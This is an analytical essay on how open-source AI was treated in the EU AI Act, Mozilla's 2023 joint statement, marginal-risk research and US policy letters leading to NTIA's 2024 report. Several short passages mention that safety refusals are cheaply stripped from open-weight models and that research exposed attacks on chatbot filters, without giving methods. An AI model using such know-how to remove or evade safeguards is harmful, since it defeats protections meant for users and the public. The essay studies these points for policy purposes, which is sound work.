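By mid-November the deal was in trouble. Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed the Spanish plan and wanted rules based on the risks of AI systems rather than on the models. Spain had also proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models. Later that month Italy joined France and Germany in a paper that called for mandatory self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

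The last trilogue opened on 6 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes a report by the news site Euractiv, which soon obtained a compromise document. The negotiators had kept the tiers and set the threshold at 10^25 operations. They had also agreed to exempt free and open-source models with public parameters from the Act, except for the copyright policy, the data summary, the systemic-risk duties and responsibilities along the supply chain. Less than a month after it had faced possible deletion, the open-source exemption was broader than the version Parliament had adopted in June.

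The drafters narrowed the exemption for open models while tidying the text. The December version exempted open models from the whole Act, with listed exceptions. The final version keeps open GPAI models inside the Act and exempts them only from named duties. As a result, open developers now owe duties that neither list mentions, such as the duty to cooperate with the Commission.

### Who can take credit for the exemption

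Much of the Act's final wording on open source comes from Parliament's text of May 2023. Article 2(12) has the same structure as Parliament's exemption for components, with the same three exceptions. Recital 103, like Parliament's Recital 12a, withholds the exemptions from components that make money, except in transactions between very small firms. The sentence in Recital 89 that encourages developers to publish "model cards and data sheets" is nearly identical to one from Parliament's Recital 12c that Open Future quoted on 11 May. The July paper came too late to have led to these passages, and Parliament's members had settled their position before LAION's April letter came out. At most, the later letters helped to keep the passages in the Act.

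Article 53(2) is different, because Parliament had excluded foundation models from its own exemption. The open-source groups' two April letters had asked for an exemption covering general-purpose AI. But the July signatories, the ones addressing the trilogue, wanted every foundation model on the market to meet the documentation duties from which Article 53(2) exempts open models.

The wording doesn't suggest influence from the April letters either. LAION's signatories had described an open-source release as including the data and training code. Article 53(2) requires the weights and information on architecture and use, but not the data or training code.

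#### National governments and their start-ups

The timing fits pressure from France, Germany and Italy much better. The exemption returned in a broader form while these governments were resisting binding rules on models. They did not get self-regulation, but a clause that spared most open models part of the paperwork would have been a natural concession. Their resistance would also explain why the Act demands less of ordinary closed models than the July signatories had been willing to accept. It explains the open-source clause less well, since the governments objected to rules on both open and closed models. Mangin doesn't connect their objection to open source.

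Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, the best-known model developers in their countries, had an obvious interest in the governments' position, and both lobbied against strict rules for foundation models. Aleph Alpha also joined Lengoo, Nyonic and the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies and entrepreneurs, in the statement of 24 October on the Spanish plan. Mistral stood to gain from Article 53(2) because it had released its first model under a free licence that September. Aleph Alpha kept its main models closed at the time, so it had little to gain from the article.

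Castro reports that the treatment of open source remained in dispute "until the final hours", and that it worried policymakers because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models. This is good evidence that industrial policy mattered, though not that Mistral asked for this clause. LAION's signatories had made a similar argument about European sovereignty in April, but governments with promising start-ups at home already had their own reason to support open models.

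#### An official's account

One person has publicly claimed credit for the exemption. In a forum thread on the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a staff member named Jordan, who had previously worked for the EU, wrote, "I was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI". Jordan didn't specify the article of the Act, the institution or the date in the post, or mention any letter.

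The claim is plausible. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) infers from the clause's conditions that its drafters understood AI development well. But the post is a brief recollection, and its author wrote it after moving to an organisation that campaigns for open source, where credit for the exemption is an advantage. If Jordan meant Parliament's exemption for components, the post identifies an author of a text that already existed when LAION wrote its letter. If Jordan meant Article 53(2), the letters could have persuaded an official who was already sympathetic, but only a draft or an email from that autumn could show that they did.

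#### The case for the July paper

The July signatories have a stronger claim to credit for the tiers. After Parliament adopted a single list of duties, they sent the negotiators a specific request for tiers, and about ten weeks later the Commission suggested something similar. Open Future had proposed the same idea in May.

But Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, wrote on 1 December that several civil-society groups also favoured tiers. It cited an earlier three-layer proposal by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, and support for tiers from Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* separately asked the negotiators to take account of open-source development. Tiers are also an obvious compromise between a Parliament that wanted duties for all models and governments that wanted none. The July paper probably helped,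 but the Act might well have included tiers without it.

The evidence that the letters influenced the exemption in Article 53(2) is weaker still. The evidence points instead to officials who already favoured open source and to governments protecting national companies. The April letters may have made the idea more familiar, but nothing in the timing or wording ties the exemption to them.

### A split among the signatories

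Two of the July signatories gave different verdicts within days of the deal. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version* called the agreement "promising" on 11 December and noted that it followed the tiered approach the organisation had supported. Creative Commons thought the exemption would give open-source developers "further breathing room". It also welcomed the data summary, which covers all training content and lets developers describe their collections and sources. Parliament's version would instead have required information specifically about copyrighted works.

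Creative Commons considered the computing threshold arbitrary and only loosely related to real-world impact, though it was glad that regulators could revise it. It also worried that developers who trained a model elsewhere would have to follow EU copyright rules once the model was available in Europe, which might make the strictest rules a global standard.

Three days later, Keller described the result for Open Future as "Frankenstein-like". He found the tiers "very similar" to what the six, including Open Future, had proposed, and saw no need to add an exemption. Well-run open projects already document their work, so exempting them from documentation duties helps them little. It does help companies that would choose an open licence to avoid those duties. Keller wanted the negotiators to limit the exemption to AI systems when they finalised the text, but they kept it for models.

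Keller is right that a closed model's developer must record its training process and test results for the authorities, while an open model's developer need not. This exemption matters less for testing than it seems to, because anyone can download an open model and test it. It matters more for training, because outsiders can't reconstruct from the weights how the developer selected the data or what it tried and abandoned. The data summary provides only part of that information.

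Others thought the exemptions were too narrow or too complicated. Castro expected the new rules to be hardest on decentralised projects with no company behind them, although he saw no reason for the law to favour open-source business models. Kazeeva concludes from a reading of the law, rather than from data about projects, that the Act discourages people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. She also thinks that its vague terms benefit "openish" systems, which are labelled open without being open in substance.

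### The Commission's guidelines and enforcement since August 2026

The Act describes a free and open-source licence only in general terms. A non-binding recital mentions the freedom to access, use, modify and redistribute a model (*Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, ai-act-law.eu). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* set a stricter test on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for these models began to apply. Under the guidelines, a licence must grant all four rights to qualify.

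Developers therefore lose the exemption if they allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence for commercial use or for services with many users. Meta's Llama licence sets such a threshold at 700 million monthly users, so the guide on Hugging Face lists Llama 3-8B as a model that doesn't qualify. It gives OLMo 2 as an example of one that does. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that also publishes its training data. The guidelines still allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

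A free licence isn't enough to qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions if the developer makes money from access to the model. The Commission considers a model monetised when the developer charges commercial users but gives academics free access, or offers the model only on its own website with paid access or advertising. Requiring users to hand over personal data for access also counts as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data solely for security. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version with advanced features, as long as the basic model remains free. LAION had recommended much the same business model in September 2023.

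The resulting category is narrower than open-weight AI, because it excludes Llama, but looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A developer can qualify without publishing its training code or a full account of its data.

The guidelines also settle who counts as a provider. A model is likely to be a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not count, however much computing power its training used. This partly addresses LAION's complaint in April 2023 that the definition was vague.

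Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Even then, they have to document only their changes. Most people who adapt an open model therefore have no provider duties. Creative Commons had hoped for such a distinction when it welcomed the deal.

It is less clear when a volunteer project counts as a provider. The Act covers only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, and the guide on Hugging Face calls the limits of that term a "somewhat open question". The guide suggests that hobbyists are unlikely to be covered and that posting a model on a public repository doesn't automatically count as commercial activity. The July signatories had wanted the Act's articles to remove this uncertainty.

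For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An open developer can therefore be fined for failing to publish a data summary or adopt a copyright policy. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on GPAI models, and whistleblowers, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ordering a model off the market is less effective against open developers, because it doesn't remove copies that people already have.

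The transparency duties of Article 50 took effect on the same day. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and generated images, video and audio must carry labels and machine-readable marks. Open-source systems must comply too, because Article 2(12) does not exempt them from these duties. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. GPAI models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including many of the open models released during the Act's negotiation, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

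## Mozilla's Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, October 2023

### The summit and the signatories

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out on 31 October 2023, while the AI Act's negotiators were still arguing over tiers. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI the day before, which required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. On 1 November the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, an international meeting about the dangers of the most advanced models. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, is a non-profit foundation that owns technology companies.

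In *A Third Way on AI*, a blog post of 7 November 2023, the Mozilla Foundation's president, Mark Surman, and a co-author complained about the summit's focus on self-regulation by AI companies and about hints that governments might license large language models. They also thought some people were using fears of existential risk to promote rules that "would shut down open-source AI". According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, Mozilla had already signed a letter from trade unions and civil-society groups that called the summit a "missed opportunity" dominated by big technology companies.

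A week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others published a letter calling on companies and governments to do more for AI safety, as The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) reported. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, signed Mozilla's statement instead.

About 70 people had signed when the statement came out, according to the news site DistilINFO. A week later, Surman and his co-author put the number at more than 1,500, and the statement's page now gives a total of 1,821. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, attributes "more than 1,800 signatories" to October 2023, but that is the later total.

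The page shows 82 of the names, all of them individuals. About 20 gave a university or research institute as their affiliation, and about 25 a company or investment firm. The rest include the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and staff of civil-society groups such as Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Of the six organisations behind the July position paper on the AI Act, only GitHub had nobody on the list. Nobody on it gave OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as an employer. At least 17 of the 82 worked for Mozilla, held one of its fellowships, or worked at a start-up that its venture fund backs.

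The signatories included people who disagreed about the EU AI Act, the main AI law then under negotiation. Two were serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, and three were from Mistral, including Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Within weeks, Barrot's government was resisting binding rules on foundation models in the trilogue, as Mistral wanted. Paul Keller of Open Future, who had proposed basic duties for every foundation model, also signed, as did Amba Kak, whose AI Now Institute had campaigned against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act.

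### What they agreed on

The signatories concede that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience shows greater public access and scrutiny "makes technology safer, not more dangerous".

The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This is easy to accept because of the word "only". A government that wanted developers to test open models before release could agree with it, and so could a company that keeps its best model closed and publishes a smaller one.

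Their warning about regulation is just as broad. Rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation", they argue, can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. They don't specify which kind is wrong. Nor do they define openness. They acknowledge a continuing debate about the word and call for investment in "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, with three goals:

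- to help people understand AI's capabilities and harms through independent research and shared knowledge
- to increase public scrutiny, partly by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
- to lower the barriers for new companies that want to build AI responsibly

The signatories name no bill, regulator or country and don't suggest who should pay for the investment. Unlike the July position paper, the statement contains no proposals that legislators could vote on.

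Mozilla's own position was much more definite. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to US senators dated 8 November, Surman (2023) called regulation necessary and wanted binding rules to cover open-source developers too. He opposed restrictive licensing, which he said would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers". He also wanted lawmakers to spread liability between the developers of a model and the companies that build on it, without making community projects too afraid of claims to operate. In a petition from the same period, Mozilla asked for "more binding rules".

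The joint statement could have included few of these positions without losing signatories. Surman told the senators to be sceptical of proposals to regulate only the companies that deploy AI. In its September letter, which LeCun had supported, LAION asked lawmakers to regulate mainly applications. When people criticised Mistral's first model for lacking safety filters, the company's founder replied that safety was the job of application developers.

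### The marginal-risk argument

The only evidence the signatories offered for their claim about safety was an appeal to history. Three of them (Arvind Narayanan, Marietje Schaake and Shayne Longpre) helped write a more careful case that December, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). It focused on marginal risk, the danger that open models add to that from closed models and older technologies such as search engines. If a criminal can get the same help from Wikipedia, restricting the model achieves little.

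Bommasani and colleagues found little rigorous evidence of added danger from open models in most cases. Any model can write disinformation, they argued, but the hard part is reaching an audience. A targeted scam email is dangerous because of the attached malware, which spam filters can look for whoever wrote the message. Models could supply facts about pathogens, but so could published scientific reports, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. They therefore thought governments would often do better to intervene at a later stage, for instance by screening the customers of companies that sell DNA.

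They made an exception for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, where open models had already caused documented harm. But a popular proposal at the time, licensing the models that take the most computing power to train, would not have helped, because the image generators used to make these images take far less computing power to train.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned this into a six-step test and applied it to two cases, with very different results. Nine of the paper's 25 authors are among the 82 names displayed on Mozilla's page.

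| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the threat? | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay people to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on home computers |
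| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful misuse | Vast numbers of images; fine-tuned models let non-experts target a specific person |
| Ease of further defence | Models help defenders too | Recalling the models isn't feasible; acting against specially tailored ones is |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
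| Verdict in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Some did not assess how serious the threat already was, or did not consider existing defences. The researchers state that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken, but such studies do not show on their own that open models make society less safe.

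The policy implications of the 2024 findings therefore depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. The findings support leaving most open models unrestricted if governments need good evidence of harm before restricting a technology, but they support waiting if developers must show that a release is safe because nobody can undo it. Kapoor and colleagues do not settle this question. They acknowledge that their test provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover unforeseen dangers. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, so the paper does not address Bengio and Hinton's warning about losing control.

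The choice of baseline causes a further difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. For example, ten successive releases that each raised the risk of some attack by 3% would together raise it by about a third. A regulator who compared each model only with those already available would approve all ten, because no single increase would look alarming.

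### Whether access makes AI safer

In Mozilla's later *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, 30 economists distinguish two kinds of safety. The first is whether developers can build products that work as they should. The economists think open-source AI generally helps here, because more people can inspect and improve it. The second is whether malicious people can misuse AI, on which they report a "vigorous debate". The October 2023 signatories did not separate the two, and their claim is much stronger for the first kind than for the second.

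Open weights have clearly helped researchers. Kapoor and colleagues call them essential for several kinds of research on security and on how models work internally. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, so other scientists can no longer repeat experiments on them. The filters on closed models also rule out some studies. One team needed an unfiltered model to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

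Some findings from open models also apply to closed ones. Surman told the senators that researchers had used open-source AI to develop a way of testing models' safety filters, including those of popular closed chatbots, and that this had revealed a possible line of attack. The companies behind those chatbots could then work on a defence, although attackers could read the same research.

A model whose weights alone are public is less transparent than the word "open" suggests. For instance, the reporter who investigated Lensa needed the training data. In a 2023 transparency index, developers of open models scored 20 percentage points higher on average than developers of closed ones, but the index doesn't measure how safe their models are. Casper and colleagues warned in 2026 that developers may have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open weights.

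Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, is an awkward case for the signatories. Surman and colleagues report that researchers quickly found that it would give instructions for making bombs and for self-harm. Public scrutiny soon exposed the problem, as the signatories would have predicted, but it could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. Mistral also didn't regard the missing filters as its responsibility.

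Safeguards remain the weakest part of the case for open weights. As the first section described, users have already removed the refusals from thousands of text models. Researchers are working on protections that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues expect a combination of methods to help substantially, but consider it unclear how effective any of them will be. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that attackers could get past the safeguards of closed models too, which is a fair objection to anyone who assumes closed models are safe. Still, a company that learns of such an attack on its own service can change the model or close the attacker's account.

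Open models are also much closer to the best closed ones than many people expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. It attributes the narrower gap to major releases in 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's first open-weight models since 2019. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, based on research from 2024 and 2025.

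Both sides can cite the short lag. It means that a restriction in one country might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months before somebody elsewhere released it. It also means that the reassuring findings of 2023 and 2024 concern much weaker models than those people can download today. Kapoor and colleagues expected their assessments to change as models improved, and their low rating for automated flaw-finding relied on the absence of known misuse at the time. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones. Signatories of the July 2026 letters to the US government would nevertheless argue that open models help cyber-defenders.

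#### The limits of the software comparison

The signatories' appeal to history draws mainly on open-source software. In *A Third Way on AI*, Surman and his co-author cite critical bugs that open source helped catch in a tool used in AI development. Bommasani and colleagues found no empirical evidence that open-source software is less secure than closed software, but they added that open models are "not the same as" open-source software.

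People who want checks before release can object, as they can to LAION's Linux comparison, that a fix helps only if users install it, and fraudsters would rather keep a model that helps them. Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to openness, accept that nobody can revoke copies of a model that has already been released.

They propose putting protections outside the model. A DNA supplier can refuse an order and an email provider can block malware, whichever model the criminal used. This is a good answer where a third party can intervene, but a much weaker one for intimate images, which people can make on a phone and share through encrypted channels. So outside scrutiny makes an open model safer mainly when someone other than the person misusing it can act on what the researchers find.

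### What came of the statement

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together 44 people to discuss what openness should mean in AI. At least 19 of the participants named in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) had signed the joint statement. The participants considered comparing marginal risks a promising way to make the debate more rigorous, and a paper on the different dimensions of openness followed in May. The organisers held a second meeting that November, on openness and safety, as an official event in the run-up to the French government's AI summit. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) sets out the resulting research agenda.

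Members of the same network took part in later campaigns. In March 2024 Mozilla organised a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose head had signed the statement. That August Mozilla (2024) commented on a California bill jointly with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, both of which had staff among the signatories. Two of the 30 economists, Karim Lakhani and Andrea Renda, had also signed in 2023. By the time of Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), a letter to European leaders, the emphasis had moved from safety to independence from foreign suppliers. Many of these people already knew one another, so the coalition may have partly existed before the statement.

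Its effect on governments is much harder to establish. Preference attainment compares what a group requested with the outcome, and the signatories made no request. The part of Biden's order on open weights can't be a result of the statement, because he signed the order the day before the statement was published. Barrot's signature probably reflects a view that the French government already held. In *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI*, published a year later, Mozilla recalls the "large coalition" of signatories and observes that policymakers have been embracing openness, but the timing alone doesn't show that the statement influenced them.

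Mozilla also had more direct ways to reach officials. It had joined nine other foundations and Vice President Harris in announcing $200 million for trustworthy AI, and Surman submitted evidence to the Senate eight days after the statement came out. His submission covers much of the same material in far more detail and does not mention the statement.

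## Letters to the Biden administration, November 2023 to July 2024

### The executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave supporters of open-weight models two reasons to worry, though it didn't restrict those models. It required the developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans and the results of their safety tests. It also told the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend a policy for such models with widely available weights. The department gave that task to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

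The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reproduces the order's examples, which include automating cyberattacks and helping non-experts make biological weapons. Built-in safeguards did not exempt a model, which makes sense for open weights because researchers have removed the safeguards from a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

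Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### The investors' letter of November 2023

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected within days. Its partner Martin Casado and others had written to Biden about possible restrictions on open-source AI by 3 November 2023, according to McNamara's blog post of that date, *Open Source AI*. The Press Herald names three signatories: Amjad Masad of the coding start-up Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm, also signed, as did the programmer John Carmack and Meta's Yann LeCun,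 who had signed Mozilla's statement that week.

The signatories objected that the order's definition was too broad. Casado told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could affect the open-source community. The complaint about cost was weak at the time, because a start-up that adapted somebody else's open model used far fewer than 10^26 operations and had nothing to report. The complaint about the definition was stronger, because the Commerce Department could lower the threshold, and "could be easily modified" might describe almost any capable model whose weights are public.

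Casado and his allies also believed that the largest AI companies welcomed regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against rules that "only the largest firms can satisfy". There was some evidence for this suspicion, since Microsoft's president had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body. In February 2024 Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). But on open models the order had asked only for a study of their benefits and risks. And not every signatory was an outsider, since LeCun worked for one of the world's largest technology companies.

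The letter's signatories wrongly told Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that researchers cannot fully explain why a model produces a particular output. Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in evidence to the UK Parliament. Casado and Carmack later admitted that the claim was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

### The letter to the Commerce Secretary, March 2024

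Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, organised *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 25 March, two days before NTIA's consultation closed. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it. The academics included Joelle Pineau, listed under McGill University, who also led AI research at Meta, and Ali Farhadi, listed under the University of Washington, who also ran the Allen Institute for AI, which signed separately.

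The organisers copied in 23 other officials, including Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, and Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls and had said in December that his team was discussing large language models. Anyone abroad can download open weights, so an export control on a model could in practice forbid its open release. This made export controls a more direct threat to open models than anything in Biden's order. The signatories asked for a public consultation if Estevez's bureau proposed such controls.

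The signatories made three main claims. The first was that open models benefit society by helping small businesses, researchers and people who check AI systems for discrimination. Journalists and civil-rights groups can test how an open model treats different groups of people without the developer's permission, which helps explain why the National Fair Housing Alliance signed. The signatories also cited estimates that open-source software is worth more than $8 trillion and appears in 96% of commercial software. The 96% figure comes from an analysis of 1,067 codebases. Both figures describe ordinary software, so they are poor evidence about AI models.

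Second, they argued that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, relying on the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Several of its authors, including Kapoor and Narayanan, signed the letter, so the signatures add little independent support for the paper's findings. The signatories also wanted better measures of risk than the amount of computing power used in training.

Third, the signatories argued that governments should tailor remedies to particular harms. They conceded that openness "may exacerbate risks from AI" in some situations, but thought that enforcing existing laws, such as those on civil rights and unfair trade, would work better than broad restrictions on model weights. They compared export controls on models to earlier controls on encryption, which had held back online commerce.

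They also suggested that such controls might violate the right to free speech, citing two rulings that computer source code is protected expression. This was their weakest argument. As they acknowledged in a footnote, the court withdrew one of the opinions when it agreed to rehear the case. Model weights also differ from source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas.

Mozilla summarised the letter as a call for policy to "focus more on AI applications, not models", which is a stronger position than the letter's text supports. The summary also fits poorly with the advice that Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, had given senators four months earlier. CDT's Kevin Bankston was more careful, urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models.

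### Two coalitions with different reasons

Both groups thought restrictions would favour the largest companies. Mozilla accused prominent developers of citing fears of misuse to hide "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". Casado and Tan made a similar claim.

Investors and founders wanted the government to regulate AI companies less, while many of the March signatories wanted open models because they make companies easier to scrutinise. The March letter began with praise for the administration's work on AI. Its signatories were also politically broader, including progressive campaigners such as Fight for the Future, market-oriented think tanks such as the R Street Institute, and Engine, which represents start-ups. Their joint request was harder for officials to dismiss as one industry's interest, but it had to leave out anything they disagreed on.

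Fortune (2024) reported in July that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz were backing Donald Trump for president because they believed Biden's policies threatened start-ups, or "Little Tech". Two weeks later, NTIA advised against restricting open models.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. The agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

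Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence about each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and step in if a model crossed them. An appendix gives the example of a language model that someone with a specialised master's degree could use to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. In that case, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA also wanted officials to track how long open models take to match closed ones, since that is how long they have to act before a dangerous capability becomes impossible to recall.

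NTIA's recommendations were less permissive than the headlines suggested. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures, and to compel them where appropriate. It also recommended criteria for deciding which models should undergo testing before developers release their weights. The November signatories had objected to much lighter requirements.

#### The comments

NTIA received 332 comments and based its findings "in large part" on them and its meetings with experts. It did not count how many commenters favoured restrictions. The endnotes quote a wide range of views, but NTIA chose the quotations, so they can't show how opinion was divided.

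The software company Databricks argued that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". OpenAI, by contrast, said that it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if they had been running copies on their own machines. Anthony Barrett wanted developers to offer controlled access first and publish the weights only once they were confident that they could manage the risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare export controls in case models with biological capabilities made them necessary, but did not ask for the controls to be imposed yet. The Center's position is the closest of the four to NTIA's own.

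#### Which arguments NTIA accepted

The March letter contained enough specific requests to compare with the report.

| Request in March 2024 | NTIA's position in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Judge open models by their marginal risk | Accepted, with an extra test for future models |
| Don't rely on computing power alone | Accepted; lists ten factors, including training data and measured capabilities |
| Avoid broad restrictions such as export controls | No restrictions for now; export law remains a possible basis for later ones |
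| Fund open research and develop standards for testing and release | Accepted; also suggests subsidies for open models |
| Involve agencies for competition, civil rights and science | Recommends cooperation between agencies and hiring experts in several fields, including civil rights |

NTIA accepted the marginal-risk approach but warned, as the signatories had not, that evidence justifying a restriction might not appear until after a dangerous release, because researchers can usually test only models that already exist. A lack of evidence about today's models therefore gives little basis for judging future ones. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

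NTIA agreed that simple size limits work badly. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model was big enough to meet the order's definition. Small models were also used to make many of the abusive sexual images that were the clearest harm NTIA found. One such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters. The November signatories had called the definition too broad, but it was much too narrow to cover these models.

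NTIA was less convinced by the argument about competition. It expected open weights to help companies that build applications, but to change little among developers of the most advanced models, who need enormous computing power. It warned that open weights could create an impression of competition while a few companies still controlled the computing power and most of the skilled staff. It noted the free speech argument and cited a legal scholar who rejects it, but left the question to the courts.

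### How much credit the letters deserve

NTIA never cites the November letter. Two of its endnotes cite a separate comment that Andreessen Horowitz submitted to the consultation, but they concern competition and the danger of relying on a few closed models rather than the recommendation against restrictions.

The March letter appears in three endnotes. One supports the use of marginal risk, and the other two support points about the value of open models for research. These citations show that NTIA's staff read the letter, but not that it changed their minds. The endnote on marginal risk also quotes 17 comments that favour the approach, from organisations including Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. Five of the 17 came from organisations that had signed the letter.

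The signatories' longer submissions probably mattered more than the letter. NTIA cites CDT's own comment in at least 12 endnotes and Mozilla's in six, on subjects from auditing methods to the cost of switching suppliers. It also draws repeatedly on a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which it could have used without the letter. The letter contributed by showing that groups with little else in common agreed on the main points.

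Several other explanations fit the outcome at least as well. Open release was already legal, and NTIA didn't find enough evidence to justify changing the rules. Davidson had led Mozilla's policy work before joining the government, so he probably didn't need persuading that openness has benefits. Other agencies were also sympathetic to open models. The government's cybersecurity agency told NTIA in May that responsibly developed open models would probably be less prone to harm than models that outsiders couldn't audit.

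The political mood had also changed. Davidson told the Associated Press that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report reflected a more balanced view (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had been lobbying for openness, and Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had spoken in favour of open-source AI. A restriction would therefore have had powerful opponents in both parties' circles even if nobody had written to Raimondo, though this doesn't prove that politics shaped the report.

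The March signatories got most of what they asked for, and one of them, the Open Technology Institute, welcomed the result in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). Their letter may have strengthened the case for assessing marginal risk and made NTIA's recommendation not to restrict open models easier to defend. But the evidence doesn't show that the letter caused the recommendation, which NTIA could easily have reached without it.

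President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond NTIA's cautious advice by encouraging open-weight models, and put NTIA in charge of meetings to promote their use by smaller businesses, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

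## Letters against California's SB 1047, 2024

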